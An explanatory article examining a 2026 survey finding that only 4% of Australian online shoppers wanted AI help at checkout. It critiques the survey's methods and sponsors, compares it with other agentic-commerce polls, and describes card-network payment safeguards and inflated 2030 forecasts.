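# The 2026 survey in which 4% of Australian online shoppers wanted AI help at checkout

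## The survey and its results

On 23 June 2026, Commerce, an American company that sells software for online stores, and the payments company PayPal published a survey of online shoppers in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the 1,000 Australians surveyed, 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping agent, which is software that can search for products, compare them and, with the shopper's permission, buy them. Only 4% wanted AI help at checkout.

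Australian and New Zealand trade reporters focused on the gap between shoppers' openness to AI-assisted shopping and their resistance to AI-assisted checkout. AdNews' *Australian shoppers want agentic AI* (2026), which came out the next day, opened with this contrast. On 26 June, Tarre (2026), in *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*, called checkout "the clearest boundary for now". How much readers can conclude from the 4% figure depends on what an agent might do at checkout, and on what Logica Research, the firm that ran the survey, asked people about it.

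### What a shopping agent does

For most of the internet's history, people carried out every step of an online purchase themselves. In a speech on 17 June 2026, a minister described a shopper who types a query, clicks a link, compares the options, abandons the cart and comes back three days later (Australian Treasury, 2026). In what the industry calls agentic commerce, AI agents carry out some or all of the steps of buying and selling. In the minister's example, a consumer asks for a birthday present for a ten-year-old who likes science, and the agent searches, compares options, checks reviews and buys the present.

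Buying the same present illustrates the stages. In discovery, a parent finds out what is available, such as microscopes, crystal-growing kits or a magazine subscription. In comparison, the parent narrows the choice to two microscopes and picks one based on price, reviews and delivery dates. Checkout comes next, and is normally when the parent first pays. The after-sale stage covers everything that follows, from tracking the parcel to returning a microscope with a cracked lens.

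An agent can handle more or less of a purchase. If it recommends a microscope and leaves a parent to order it, it has given advice. In an approved purchase, the agent also fills the basket, enters the address and shows the total, but doesn't pay until the parent confirms. In an unsupervised purchase, the agent pays without asking for confirmation. The parent may have set limits beforehand, such as a maximum price of $80 and delivery by Friday, and learns from the receipt which microscope the agent picked.

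Companies that write about agentic commerce often mean AI that handles the whole purchase. In IBM's *Own the agentic commerce experience*, for example, shoppers state their needs and AI does everything else, from comparing prices to arranging the transaction. Commerce and PayPal used one term, "agentic shopping tools", for AI assistants that can research products, compare them and buy for the shopper. The 63% who expressed interest in trying such a tool may include both people who wanted help only with research and people who wanted AI to complete the purchase too.

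An agent that can buy things doesn't necessarily do so on its own. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of UK regulators, notes that agents vary in autonomy and that most of those in use at the time needed close supervision and handled a limited number of steps. "AI assistance at checkout" could therefore mean software that fills in an address form, which involves much less than handing over a credit card.

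### Who answered

Logica Research surveyed 3,000 people online in March and April 2026, 1,000 in each of the three countries. Respondents had to be at least 18 and to have bought something online in the previous month.

The survey covered only recent online shoppers, so its results don't show what Australians in general want. It excluded people who rarely or never buy online. They are probably less interested in AI shopping than the respondents were, and if so, 63% is too high a figure for the whole adult population, though the survey can't confirm this.

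It is less clear how Logica found its 1,000 Australians. Tarre described them as "randomly selected", but the methodology note in Commerce's international press release, *Two-Thirds of Consumers Are Ready to Try Agentic Shopping* (2026), contains nothing about random selection or any other recruitment method. Online surveys commonly use panels of people who have signed up to answer questions, rather than people picked at random from the population. The usual calculation of sampling error (how far off a figure could be because of who happened to be picked) assumes something close to random selection.

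### The Australian answers

While 57% of the Australian respondents used AI in their daily lives, only 20% used AI tools when shopping. At least 37% therefore used AI for other things but not for shopping. The Australian Marketing Institute reported a higher figure from PayPal Australia and the polling company YouGov, who found that half of Australians had adopted AI assistants for shopping.

Of the people who shopped with AI, 53% said they spent less time looking for products than they did with traditional methods. Only 20% of respondents, or about 200 people, shopped with AI, so the 53% represents a little over 100 people. These were their own impressions; nobody timed the searches. The published figures also do not show whether the time saved led to better purchases.

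Of the roughly 800 non-users, 57% said they may try AI shopping tools within the next year. (This figure is unrelated to the 57% who use AI in daily life.) If all of them did and no current user stopped, use would rise from 20% to about 66% of online shoppers. That is an upper limit and a weak basis for a forecast, because people who say they may try something have committed to very little.

The figure 79% also appears twice. In one result, 79% expected agentic shopping tools to offer payment security at least equal to that of existing payment methods. It is hard to think of a reason to want less, so this expectation does not show that a respondent was anxious about security. In the other, 79% wanted AI tools to help with their online shopping "in some way" in the future. Since only 63% were interested in trying an agentic tool, at least 16% of the sample wanted some kind of AI help but did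 not say they were interested in an agent.

Commerce listed concerns about unauthorised purchases, bank account breaches and personal data security among the leading barriers in Australia, but gave no Australian percentages for them.

Tarre's article includes two more results that are not in the international release. Of the Australians surveyed, 45% expected technology groups such as Google and Apple to launch agentic shopping tools first, and 38% trusted payment providers such as PayPal most to deliver the tools safely. Tarre took these results to mean that shoppers see payment providers as the safer option. That may well be right, but the 45% figure only measures who shoppers expect to move first. Comparing trust would require the share of Australians who trusted technology companies most, which the article doesn't give.

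The 38% who chose payment providers were a minority, and it is also unclear which companies Tarre meant by the term. Commerce's account of the American results listed online payment providers such as PayPal separately from traditional ones such as Visa and Mastercard, with technology companies and marketplaces as the other two categories. If Tarre's "payment providers" combines the first two, 38% is less than the half they would get if shoppers picked among the four at random. If it means only PayPal and its direct rivals, 38% is well above the quarter they would get at random.

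### The missing question

Neither the international release nor the Australian coverage includes the wording of the question behind the 4% figure, so the figure could mean at least two things.

Logica might have asked respondents to tick every shopping stage at which they would like AI help. If so, 96% of Australian online shoppers left checkout unticked even though they could choose as many stages as they liked, which comes close to a rejection. Or it might have asked for the one stage at which they would like help most. In that case, the 96% could include people who wanted help at checkout but wanted it more with research. The 4% would then show only that checkout was hardly anyone's first choice, which is a much weaker finding and not a very surprising one, since checkout on most sites takes a few minutes and comparing products can take an evening.

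Commerce's summary is compatible with a question that made respondents choose and with one that let them tick every option. The company reported that consumers in all three markets "primarily" want AI assistance during product research and comparison "rather than" during checkout, and AdNews described shoppers as "consistently preferring" help in the earlier phase. This wording fits a forced choice slightly better, but press releases are often loosely worded, so it is weak evidence. The release and the coverage also omit the share of Australians who wanted help with research or comparison, a figure that would make the 4% easier to interpret.

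Since 63% of the sample were interested in trying an agentic shopping tool, at least 59% were interested but did not ask for AI assistance at checkout, even though Commerce's definition of the tool includes the ability to make purchases. Perhaps Logica did not show respondents that definition, or perhaps they read it and pictured themselves using only the tool's other two functions.

### The American and British answers

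The three countries gave similar answers to most of the questions for which Commerce released comparable figures.

| | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in trying an agentic shopping tool | 63% | 67% | 64% |
| Use AI in daily life | 57% | 66% | 62% |
| Use AI tools when shopping | 20% | 28% | 21% |
| Spend less time looking for products (users of AI tools only) | 53% | 50% | 54% |
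| Want AI tools to help with online shopping in some way in future | 79% | 81% | 70% |
| Expect payment security at least equal to existing methods | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Want AI assistance at checkout | 4% | no figure in the releases | no figure in the releases |

Americans were somewhat ahead in using AI, both in general and for shopping. Australians and Britons differed by only one point each on interest and current use, too little to draw conclusions from. The only sizeable difference between them was in the share who wanted AI help in some way in the future, 79% against 70%, which Commerce did not explain.

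The releases give no American or British figure to compare with the 4% in the last row, so they don't show whether Australians are unusually wary of AI at checkout. Commerce's statement that shoppers in all three markets wanted help mainly with research suggests that they are not. In *What 3,000 Consumers Told Us About the Future of AI Shopping*, an article on the website of Commerce's subsidiary BigCommerce, Marxuach (2026) likewise wrote that consumers in every market "overwhelmingly preferred" help with discovery and research. Low demand for AI help at checkout is therefore probably common to all three markets, though its level in the other two is unknown.

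When Logica asked Americans why they resisted using AI for shopping, the most common answer, at 49%, was that they enjoy the process of shopping. Payments companies can't address that reason by improving security.

In a separate UK release, Commerce (2026) reported that 43% of shoppers were concerned about an AI buying a product without their approval, 39% about breaches of their bank account, 32% about the purchase of the wrong product and 29% about privacy violations or leaks of personal data. British respondents rated purchase confirmation as the feature that would make them most willing to use the technology. Across the three countries, Marxuach listed purchase confirmation alongside fraud protection and the ability to cancel without penalty.

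British respondents mostly wanted AI to help them get a lower price. Asked for reasons, 31% chose finding the retailer with the best price more easily, 28% finding every promotion and discount, and 23% getting an alert when a product is cheaper elsewhere. Among those who did not yet use AI for shopping, 62% said they planned to try it within a year. The nearest Australian figure is the 57% who "may" try it. It is impossible to tell from the wording whether Logica asked the same question in both countries and the two press offices paraphrased it differently.

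British shoppers' distrust extended beyond payment. One in five non-users questioned the accuracy of the information that AI tools provide. Of all respondents, 55% said it was important that sponsored content and advertisements be clearly identifiable, and 46% believed that brands and retailers should not be able to pay for preferential treatment by AI shopping tools. Marxuach reported that 55% of Americans rated the transparency of sponsored content as extremely or very important. These objections concern discovery and comparison, the stages at which shoppers most want AI. If a retailer pays to put a more expensive product at the top of the list, an AI agent can cost its user money without handling the payment. Neither the international release nor the Australian coverage gives an Australian figure on paid placement, so the Australian story was only about checkout.

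### From the releases to the headlines

The survey produced a different headline in each market. The international release reported that consumers were ready to try agentic shopping but wanted human approval before AI could buy. In Britain, the headline of ChannelX's *64% of UK Consumers Want Agentic Shopping* (2026) also included the 46% who object to sponsored results. The Australian headline focused on the 4% of online shoppers who wanted AI help at checkout.

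The international release does not include the 4% figure, the 57% of non-users who may try AI tools, or a remark by Shannon Ingrey, Commerce's general manager for the Asia-Pacific region, that Australians are "not ready to let it shop for them just yet". AdNews and Tarre report all three. The most likely explanation is that Commerce and PayPal issued an Australian version of the announcement, as Commerce did for Britain, and that both outlets worked from it. If so, the 4% is the sponsors' own figure, which they chose to leave out of the international release, and its absence does not suggest an error.

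The international release says 79% of Australians want AI tools to help with their online shopping "in some way in the future", while AdNews and Tarre both say 79% want AI to play "a greater role" in it. The second claim is stronger, because it excludes shoppers who already ask a chatbot for gift ideas and only want to keep doing that. Since both outlets used the same phrase, it probably came from the Australian announcement, but the milder version is safer to rely on. It is also easier to reconcile with the finding that only 4% want AI help at checkout, which would seem to contradict nearly four-fifths wanting a greater role for AI.

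The description of the 4% also changed slightly. AdNews reported that these respondents "desired AI assistance at checkout"; Tarre placed the assistance "at the point of payment". Checkout also includes the delivery address, the discount code and the last look at the order, so a shopper might welcome an AI that found a working discount code but refuse to give it a card number. Tarre also inferred that consumers "still want to make the final purchase decision themselves". This is plausible, and the British enthusiasm for purchase confirmation supports it, but the 4% alone does not establish it, because the figure measures where people want assistance, not who they think should decide.

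### What the sponsors sell

Commerce owns BigCommerce, whose software runs online stores, and Feedonomics, which prepares merchants' product data for the places where shoppers might find it. PayPal processes payments and has been extending that business to AI agents. It promotes two services on a page for merchants, Agent Ready Payments and Store Sync, along with a partnership that makes products available to users of the AI search company Perplexity.

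The two sponsors also do business with each other. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce Bets on Agentic Commerce With Expanded PayPal Pact* describes an integration, announced on 29 April, that lets BigCommerce's merchants use Store Sync to connect their catalogues, inventory and order management to AI services. Eight weeks later the partners published the survey, which found that shoppers wanted AI help with finding and comparing products, the activity these connections are meant to support.

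Some of the results suit Commerce. If shoppers use AI mainly to discover and compare products, a retailer's first task is to make its product information readable by AI models. Ingrey drew that conclusion when presenting the finding, telling retailers to make their product data "rich enough for AI to compare and recommend". Marxuach's article gives the same advice and ends with an invitation to request a demonstration of BigCommerce. Commerce was already promoting this message before the survey. In September 2025 it published a study of 1,000 consumers across the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, and an executive concluded from it that brands that show up inside AI platforms will be the ones to earn loyalty.

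PayPal's interest lies in the results about security and trust. In its marketing to businesses, it compares current doubts about agentic AI to early scepticism about online payments and offers its own reputation as the remedy. The 79% who expect payment security as good as today's fit that pitch, and the 38% who trust payment providers most fit it even better. The results on trust were less favourable to PayPal in the other two countries. Commerce described trust among American and British shoppers as balanced between technology companies, payment firms and marketplaces, and Marxuach wrote that consumers had not settled on any one type of company. Of these results on trust, the Australian press reported the Australian figure, which favours payment providers.

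None of this makes the numbers false. Logica did the fieldwork, and companies often commission surveys about their own markets. Any bias is more likely to come from which results the sponsors released, and how they worded them, than from the counting. The 4% would be an odd figure for PayPal to invent, because on the page promoting its agent services, the company tells merchants that consumers expect AI assistants to handle everything from inspiration to checkout "in a single flow".

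## The view that shoppers want an adviser and not a buyer

Commerce's executives took the survey to mean that shoppers want AI to advise them but would rather do the buying themselves. AdNews reported Shannon Ingrey's remark that Australians weren't yet ready to let AI shop for them. Sharon Gee, who is in charge of AI for products at Commerce, said consumers in all three countries want to save time and money but "aren't ready to trust agents as an autonomous buyer".

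Both executives left open the possibility that people who aren't ready yet may be ready later. Marxuach went further and called it a misconception that AI will end up making people's shopping decisions for them. In this view, people want AI to make them better shoppers, and would want this even if every payment were perfectly safe. The share who want AI help at checkout would then stay low for years.

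### Why people might keep checkout for themselves

Handing over checkout saves very little time. A parent choosing a microscope might spend an hour on reviews and prices, then a few seconds paying on a site that already has the family's card and address. An agent that does the research saves most of the hour. If it also pays, it saves only a few more seconds, and the parent still has to check the order. None of the surveys timed these steps, but people's stated reasons for using AI are consistent with this. In a December 2025 survey of 403 Americans, reported in *Agentic Commerce* (Godreau, 2026), the top reasons were saving time on research and comparing options easily, each at 43%.

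Saving only five seconds explains why shoppers would be indifferent to AI help at checkout better than it explains why they would refuse it. But Wilson (2026), in *Shopping with AI*, a paper for the polling company Ipsos, reported that 52% of people across 15 countries would not use AI to buy things automatically.

One explanation is that people decide what they want only when they have to commit. Wilson describes using Google's Gemini to narrow a choice of electric bikes to two, then asking cycling friends and riding both before picking one. The parent may decide only on the order page, where $80 looks like a lot for a hobby that could last a month. An agent that pays without asking removes that chance to reconsider. People also seem to want to keep making some choices themselves that have little to do with payment. In a survey by the logistics company Radial, reported by Chain Store Age,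 47% would use AI to find the best price, but only 12% would use it to choose a replacement for something out of stock.

The most common reason resistant Americans gave in Commerce's survey was that they enjoy shopping (49%), but this fits the adviser view poorly. People mostly enjoy browsing and comparing, and hardly anyone enjoys entering payment and delivery details, so someone who loves shopping has more reason to turn down an AI adviser than help with paying. Enjoyment may explain why some people avoid AI shopping altogether, but not why others want AI's advice without its help at checkout.

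A better explanation is that a mistake matters more when AI does the buying. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but after a bad purchase they have spent the money and have a parcel to send back. In Godreau's survey, 65% had used AI to research products, yet only 17% generally trusted the products it recommended. People can use advice they don't trust because they can check it before acting on it, but they can't check an unsupervised purchase before it is made. This is also the reason most likely to weaken with time, because much of the worry would go if shoppers could reverse an agent's mistakes easily and for free.

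### The same divide in other countries

Polls in many other places have found that shoppers are more open to AI advice than to AI buying, though their questions differed. For Wilson's paper, Ipsos asked people whether they had used AI, or would consider using it, for 13 shopping tasks. The consulting firm McKinsey asked Europeans how comfortable they were with AI at different stages of shopping; its *Europe's agentic commerce moment* sets out the argument, and its *AI to browse but not to buy* gives the main percentages. The *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which Visa commissioned from PYMNTS Intelligence, covers the tasks people would delegate to an agent. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the digital identity company Signicat, whose product chief concluded that customers want "a copilot, not an autopilot".

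| Source | Who answered | Advice | Buying or paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 7,954 people aware of AI tools, 15 countries, March 2026 | 70% have used AI for product research or would consider it | 33% have let AI buy automatically or would consider it |
| McKinsey | Consumers in France, Germany and the UK | 56% are comfortable with AI suggesting options while people decide | 47% are uncomfortable with AI managing recurring purchases automatically |
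| PYMNTS Intelligence | 5,241 adults in the US, Brazil and the UAE, March 2026 | 56% would let an agent search and compare | 35% would let an agent use saved payment details |
| Gibson | European consumers (sample size not given) | 65% welcome help with tasks such as finding information and completing forms | 19% would trust AI with a small purchase, 8% with a large one |
| Godreau | 403 US consumers, December 2025 | 54% would hand over finding the best price | 4% would hand over completing a purchase |

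Two other publications reported similar findings. PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026) drew on a May survey in which people readily accepted AI for discovery and comparison but wanted human oversight of payments and irreversible decisions. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 13,500 people in 15 European countries. Its *56% of Europe is already shopping with AI. Is your store ready?* reported that AI was the leading channel for comparing products among people who shop with it, while traditional channels still led for purchases.

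The surveys show a gap in the same direction but of different sizes. Godreau's 4% matches the Australian figure, but 19% of the same 403 Americans were interested in AI that reorders products automatically, and 27% would be comfortable completing a purchase inside an AI platform if the checkout felt secure. Eight months later, MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reported that the marketing agency Croud had found 69% of Americans open to AI purchasing on their behalf. The difference probably arises because few people name buying as a job they would hand over, while many will say they are open to it when a pollster suggests it. Opinion is unlikely to have moved from 4% to 69% in eight months.

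PYMNTS Intelligence's figures also suggest that people's willingness to use an agent declines gradually rather than stopping at checkout. While 56% would let an agent search and compare, 46% would let it start a return, 44% would let it begin a purchase that they then approve, and 35% would let it use saved payment details. Only 6% would give it full autonomy. Asked about merchants' AI features, 20% refused any access to payment data and 18% refused any access to shopping data. Those two figures should be further apart if people saw payment as a special boundary.

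The 44% figure shows a weakness in the adviser view. Wanting the last word is a good reason to refuse an unsupervised purchase, but not one in which the agent fills in the forms and the shopper makes the final click. Signicat's respondents welcomed help with completing forms, which make up much of checkout.

Ipsos's results suggest that many people will accept an AI buyer if they have already chosen the product. The 33% in the table rises to 54% when the AI watches a price and buys once it drops. In both cases the AI can spend money without a final check, but a shopper who sets a price alert has usually picked the item. More people refused to let AI create a shopping list (38%) than refused to let it buy on a price drop (35%), even though a list costs nothing. These answers fit the idea that people want to choose for themselves better than the idea that they won't let software buy.

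The differences between countries count against the view that the preference comes from the nature of shopping. In China, 66% had let AI buy automatically or would consider it, and in India 60%, compared with 16% in Canada and Japan and 17% in France. Paying with a saved card is quick in all five countries. Wilson links the gap to trust. In India, 73% trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, compared with 25% in Canada. The countries differ in many other ways, so trust may be only part of the explanation. Far fewer people had actually let AI buy for them than were open to it, at 21% in China and 24% in India.

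### Groceries and other repeat purchases

If people keep checkout for themselves because they make up their minds there, they should care less about it when there is little to decide, as when a household buys the same dishwasher tablets every month. McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* predicts that shoppers will delegate most for groceries and household basics and least for things like luxury handbags, where choosing is part of the pleasure. McKinsey points to Amazon's Subscribe & Save, which sends repeat orders on a schedule. About 23% of US Amazon shoppers had at least one active Subscribe & Save order in 2024. Actual purchases are stronger evidence than survey answers, but these shoppers chose the product and the schedule themselves and delegated only the repeat ordering.

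Survey answers support the prediction only in part. In Godreau's survey, 19% of respondents were interested in automatic reordering, well above the 4% who would let AI complete a purchase, but 36% wanted an alert when they were running low, which leaves the order to them. Asked where they would be comfortable using AI to shop at all, 40% chose household essentials, the highest figure for any category. Groceries got 25%, behind electronics at 37%, and pet supplies, which owners buy repeatedly, got 11%. In PYMNTS Intelligence's survey, 17% would let an agent automatically reorder a routine purchase, slightly fewer than the 20% who would let it buy when a price fell below a set level. More respondents, 41%, would let it manage their subscriptions.

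In Europe, McKinsey found that people were least comfortable with AI that acts continuously, for example by reordering household staples. The argument from choice predicts the opposite, because repeat purchases involve less choice. But the discomfort is sensible, because a standing order takes control away for longer than a single order does. It can keep sending coffee for months after the household has switched to tea, because nobody looks at it any more.

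The amount of money matters too. Ipsos surveyed 557 Americans who would let AI buy for them depending on the product or its cost, and asked how much it could spend. The limit was under $10 for 22%, $10 to $49 for 26%, $50 to $99 for 23%, $100 to $249 for 16% and $250 or more for 8%. These shares add up to 95%, so each person probably named one upper limit. If so, about half of this fairly willing group set a limit below $50. Fear of a costly mistake explains these limits better than the time saved does, since paying $300 takes no longer than paying $10.

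Most of these surveys were done only once, so they can't show whether the preference lasts. Ipsos' *AI can shop for you. But will consumers let it?* (2026) compares Canadians' answers to the same questions about AI and grocery shopping in December 2024 and July 2026. In the 2026 survey of 2,000 people, only 26% would let AI make the final purchase decision, essentially the same share as before, although AI shopping products had multiplied in between. This is the best evidence that the preference lasts, especially since groceries should be the easiest purchases for people to leave to AI.

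The evidence is still not conclusive. Nineteen months is a short time, and Canadians didn't become more willing to take advice either. In the first survey, 63% would try a brand that AI suggested, and in the second, 61% would. They may have stayed lukewarm about AI shopping as a whole. In *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, Webster (2026) expects more change, arguing that consumers hand over control "one key at a time" and that experience with AI helps predict who is ready first. Experience may make people more willing, or people who already like AI may both use it more and trust it with more.

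### What retailers would compete on

If shoppers want only an adviser, a retailer's sale depends on whether the AI shortlists its product. Tarre suggested that competition could shift from the checkout page to the quality of product information, because sellers with incomplete data may never appear. A listing that calls a microscope "perfect for curious kids" and gives the magnification only in a photo may be hard for an AI to compare. A listing with labelled fields for magnification, recommended age, price, stock and delivery date is much easier. McKinsey also points to consistent product names, claims backed by evidence, and good reviews from customers and experts.

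PYMNTS Intelligence also surveyed 1,185 merchants in the US, Brazil and the UAE. Only 15% had structured data ready for AI agents, and only 23% could clearly tell which visits and purchases came through AI. Most would therefore struggle to know whether better data had brought them any customers.

An adviser can benefit a retailer even if it never handles payment. Walmart presents its AI assistant, Sparky, as a helper and leaves every purchase decision to the shopper. According to Wilson, shoppers who use Sparky build baskets 35% larger than those of shoppers who use traditional search, partly because it suggests extras such as charcoal and tongs for a barbecue. Some of the difference may arise because people planning a big shop have more reason to ask for help.

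Better product data would help retailers even if the adviser view is wrong, because an agent has to find a product before it can buy it. The view matters more for what a retailer builds next. McKinsey says agents need accurate stock, shipping and returns information to fill a basket, and that merchants must support spending limits, purchase records and easy cancellation before agents can pay safely. A retailer that believes shoppers will keep checkout for themselves can put off the work on payments, though this is riskier if it sells detergent than if it sells handbags.

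## The view that safer payments will win shoppers over

Card networks, banks and payment companies think shoppers are reluctant to let software buy things only because they lack protection. They expect shoppers to change their minds once they can set spending limits, approve purchases and undo mistakes. If they are right, the 4% who wanted AI help at checkout reflects how few safeguards people had seen by early 2026, and the figure should rise as the safeguards arrive.

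PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this case most clearly. In a survey of 2,299 American adults in late 2025, 69% were at least somewhat interested in having an AI assistant handle grocery shopping and meal planning, and 66% in having it manage bills. The researchers concluded that the barriers were "largely design solvable", because trust rose when people could approve an action first, reverse it or call in a human. Among people who shop without AI, 26% trusted their bank to provide such an assistant and 21% trusted a card network, but only 3% trusted an AI company. People might therefore trust an agent more if their bank provided it.

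According to Deloitte's *Future of commerce*, almost half of consumers in Asia Pacific are reluctant to complete transactions without stronger security assurances. TechNode Global reported that the British firm Juniper Research considers trust the main barrier to agentic commerce. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026), Mastercard's US co-president, Chiro Aikat, said that loyalty, ease of use and control will also decide whether people adopt agentic commerce.

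### How an agent pays

In an ordinary online card payment, the shop sends the card number through the card network to the shopper's bank, which approves or declines the payment. A parent could give an agent that number, but the agent could then spend up to the card's limit at any shop, and the bank would have no reliable way to tell the agent from the parent or from a thief.

The card networks' systems for agents are meant to fix this. The Business Council of Australia's *Mastercard* describes the order of events in Agent Pay, Mastercard's system: an agent can start a payment only after Mastercard has verified the agent, captured what the user wants and obtained explicit consent. Visa's tools cover similar ground, and Fintech News Singapore's *Visa Agentic Ready* lists payment tokens, authentication and spending controls among them. The details differ, but the purchase of a child's microscope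 would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's developer registers it with the card network, which checks who runs it. Shops can then distinguish it from an unknown bot.
2. The parent gives an instruction and sets limits: a microscope for a ten-year-old, costing no more than $80, with delivery by Friday. The Paypers' *Mastercard one in ten shoppers to use AI by 2030* gives the industry's name for the scope of this permission, "payment intent".
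3. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that it can restrict to one agent, merchant or amount. The agent doesn't need the real number.
4. The parent consents, either to the chosen microscope and its total (an approved purchase) or in advance to the instruction and the limits (an unsupervised one).
5. The agent gives the shop the token. The network matches it to the parent's card and passes the request to the bank, which checks the account, the limits and any signs of fraud before it approves or declines.
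6. The companies involved keep a record of the agent, the permission and the payment, in case the parent later disputes it.

In September 2026, the e-commerce company Cleverbridge (2026) announced a purchase in France made by an AI agent, to which the cardholder consented with a passkey. A passkey is a login credential that is stored on a phone or computer and usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, so a stranger who knew the cardholder's password couldn't have given that consent.

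### Which fears the safeguards answer

Of the four fears that Commerce's British respondents named, the payment steps answer some much better than others.

| Fear | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved purchase | Consent, the token's limits and the bank's check | In an unsupervised purchase, anything within the limits counts as approved |
| Stolen card details | The token, which is of little use outside its limits | A thief who takes over the parent's account with the agent might still place orders |
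| Leak of personal data | The token, which hides the card number | The agent still learns the family's address, budget and plans |
| Wrong product | The spending limit, which caps the loss, and the record of what the parent asked for | No step checks whether the product is suitable |

Suppose the agent buys a $74 microscope that works only when plugged into a computer, and the child doesn't have one. The agent is registered, the price is under $80 and the parcel arrives on Thursday, so the bank has no reason to decline. The token proves that the parent permitted the payment, but not that the purchase was wise. An approval screen would help if it showed that the microscope needs a computer and the parent read it. The record would help if the parent had asked for a microscope that works on its own, although it wouldn't settle who must refund the money.

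In the survey behind Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce*, Australians' top concern was whether an AI agent would buy the right thing.

The evidence that tokens reduce fraud also comes from a different setting, in which people did the shopping. Visa's *What happens when AI becomes the shopper?* cites a comparison of fraud rates for tokens and ordinary card numbers from Visa's 2022 financial year. Tokens should still make stolen card details less useful when an agent pays, but these data can't show how often agents will misread instructions or fall for fake shops.

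### The Australian trials

On 28 January 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Australia's first authenticated agent transactions on its network. In one, an agent bought tickets from Event Cinemas with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. In the other, an agent booked accommodation in Thredbo, a ski resort in New South Wales, with a Westpac credit card. The payments company IPSI processed both transactions, and both used Matilda, a language model built by the Australian company Maincode.

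The cinema purchase showed that the cardholder's bank, the cinema and the cinema's payment provider could recognise that an agent was paying with the cardholder's consent. This improves on an agent typing in a card number, because a bank that can recognise agents can treat their payments differently.

The trials provide much less evidence about whether shoppers want this. Mastercard didn't report how many people took part, whether they were ordinary customers or how often the agent chose badly. Monica Wegner of Commonwealth Bank called them "early, controlled trials". The cinema purchase was also easy, since there is little to get wrong with a ticket for a particular film and time, while two $80 microscopes can differ in many ways. Event Cinemas and the Thredbo resort both belong to the entertainment company EVT, so the trials probably didn't test how an agent copes with unrelated sellers.

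Visa brought its Agentic Ready programme to Australia on 30 April. IT Brief Australia's *Visa adds Australian banks to AI payments programme* (2026) named nine early participants: ANZ, Bank of Melbourne, BankSA, Cuscal, ING, Latitude Financial, NAB, St. George and Zip. Visa (2026) described the first phase as a way for card issuers to test payments by AI agents in a "controlled, production-grade environment", which works like the live system. The programme involves far more of the banking industry than Mastercard's two purchases did, but it demonstrated less in public, as IT Brief Australia reported no purchase by an Australian customer.

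Visa wants AI agents to do much more than buy cinema tickets. Alan Machet, who runs its business in the region, described an agent that plans a family's weekly groceries across several supermarkets, weighs price, diet and delivery, and pays for everything at once. ANZ called the programme "a first practical step".

In *AI shopping agents are coming to Australian retail*, the property consultancy JLL expected some early products to launch in Australia "as soon as 2026". In November, however, Visa's programme was still at the testing stage. More than 100 card issuers in ten Asia-Pacific markets had joined the first phase, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、SFFでAIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備とステーブルコイン送金など4施策を発表* (2026). On 18 November, Visa began a second phase with more than 50 shops, payment processors and other companies involved in accepting card payments. These companies will test agents' transactions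 and look for gaps in their own systems. Visa expects more partners to join during 2027.

Mastercard had launched Agent Pay in the United States by January, but worldwide use remained low. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), published on 26 October, Mastercard's head of product called the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point". A day later, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that agentic commerce would remain "very small" relative to Visa's business over the next year. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that remark along with an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents were involved in 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. If both figures are right, the average purchase involving an agent was about half the value of the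 average online purchase.

### The forecast for 2030

Mastercard's January announcement also forecast that agentic commerce "could influence" 55% of all Australian consumer transactions by 2030, worth up to A$670 billion. Post & Parcel's *Australia Post* put Australians' online shopping in 2025 at A$82.6 billion, about an eighth of that sum. Mastercard's figure must therefore include a lot of spending in physical shops and on services.

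The figures match those in *New minds, new markets*, a study by the technology services company Cognizant and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, so it is almost certainly the source. But the 55% in the study is the share of consumer spending that "AI-friendly consumers" will account for by 2030, whatever they buy and however they buy it. It would include petrol that a 30-year-old who likes AI pays for by tapping a card at the counter.

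Cognizant forecast that AI enthusiasts in the US would spend $4.4 trillion a year by 2030, but it put the same group's spending at the start of the period at $4.1 trillion. More than nine-tenths of the forecast spending was therefore already happening before AI agents could buy much.

It is also unclear whose spending the forecast counts. Cognizant classed 25% of consumers as AI enthusiasts. To account for 55% of spending, they would have to spend, on average, nearly four times as much per person as other consumers. Most of the enthusiasts were aged 18 to 44, and Cognizant may have counted the spending of a much larger share of that age group. If so, the forecast depends more on the age of Australia's shoppers than on their use of AI.

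As the number spread, the wording grew stronger, and a forecast about who will be spending money became one about how they will spend it. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) stayed close to the original, describing the enthusiasts as controlling 30% to 55% of purchasing power. Cognizant (2025) had already called their spending "AI-influenced" in its press release. In *AI could drive over half of consumer spending by 2030 in Australia* (2025), an article on a consulting news site, Cognizant's Australian manager spoke of 55% of transactions being "influenced by AI". Mastercard then attributed the influence to agentic commerce.

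The currency of the 670 billion figure is also doubtful. Cognizant's *Savvy Australian Consumers eager to embrace AI shopping experiences* gives A$903 billion for what appears to be the same group, which suggests that the 670 billion was in US dollars. If so, Mastercard understated the sum, although it still overstated what the sum meant.

Other forecasts use "influence" just as loosely. Mastercard's *Adopt with intent* estimates that AI could influence nearly $1.5 trillion of Australian household spending by 2030. If A$670 billion were 55% of all consumer spending, that spending would total only about A$1.2 trillion, so Mastercard's two figures can't both be right on the same definition. Australia Post's narrower forecast is that agentic AI will influence 30% of digital commerce transactions by 2030. Godreau's distinction is more useful, estimating that agents could assist with 55% of e-commerce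 spending but drive only 18% autonomously. If a parent asks an AI to compare microscopes and then orders one without its help, the purchase could count towards the 55% but not the 18%.

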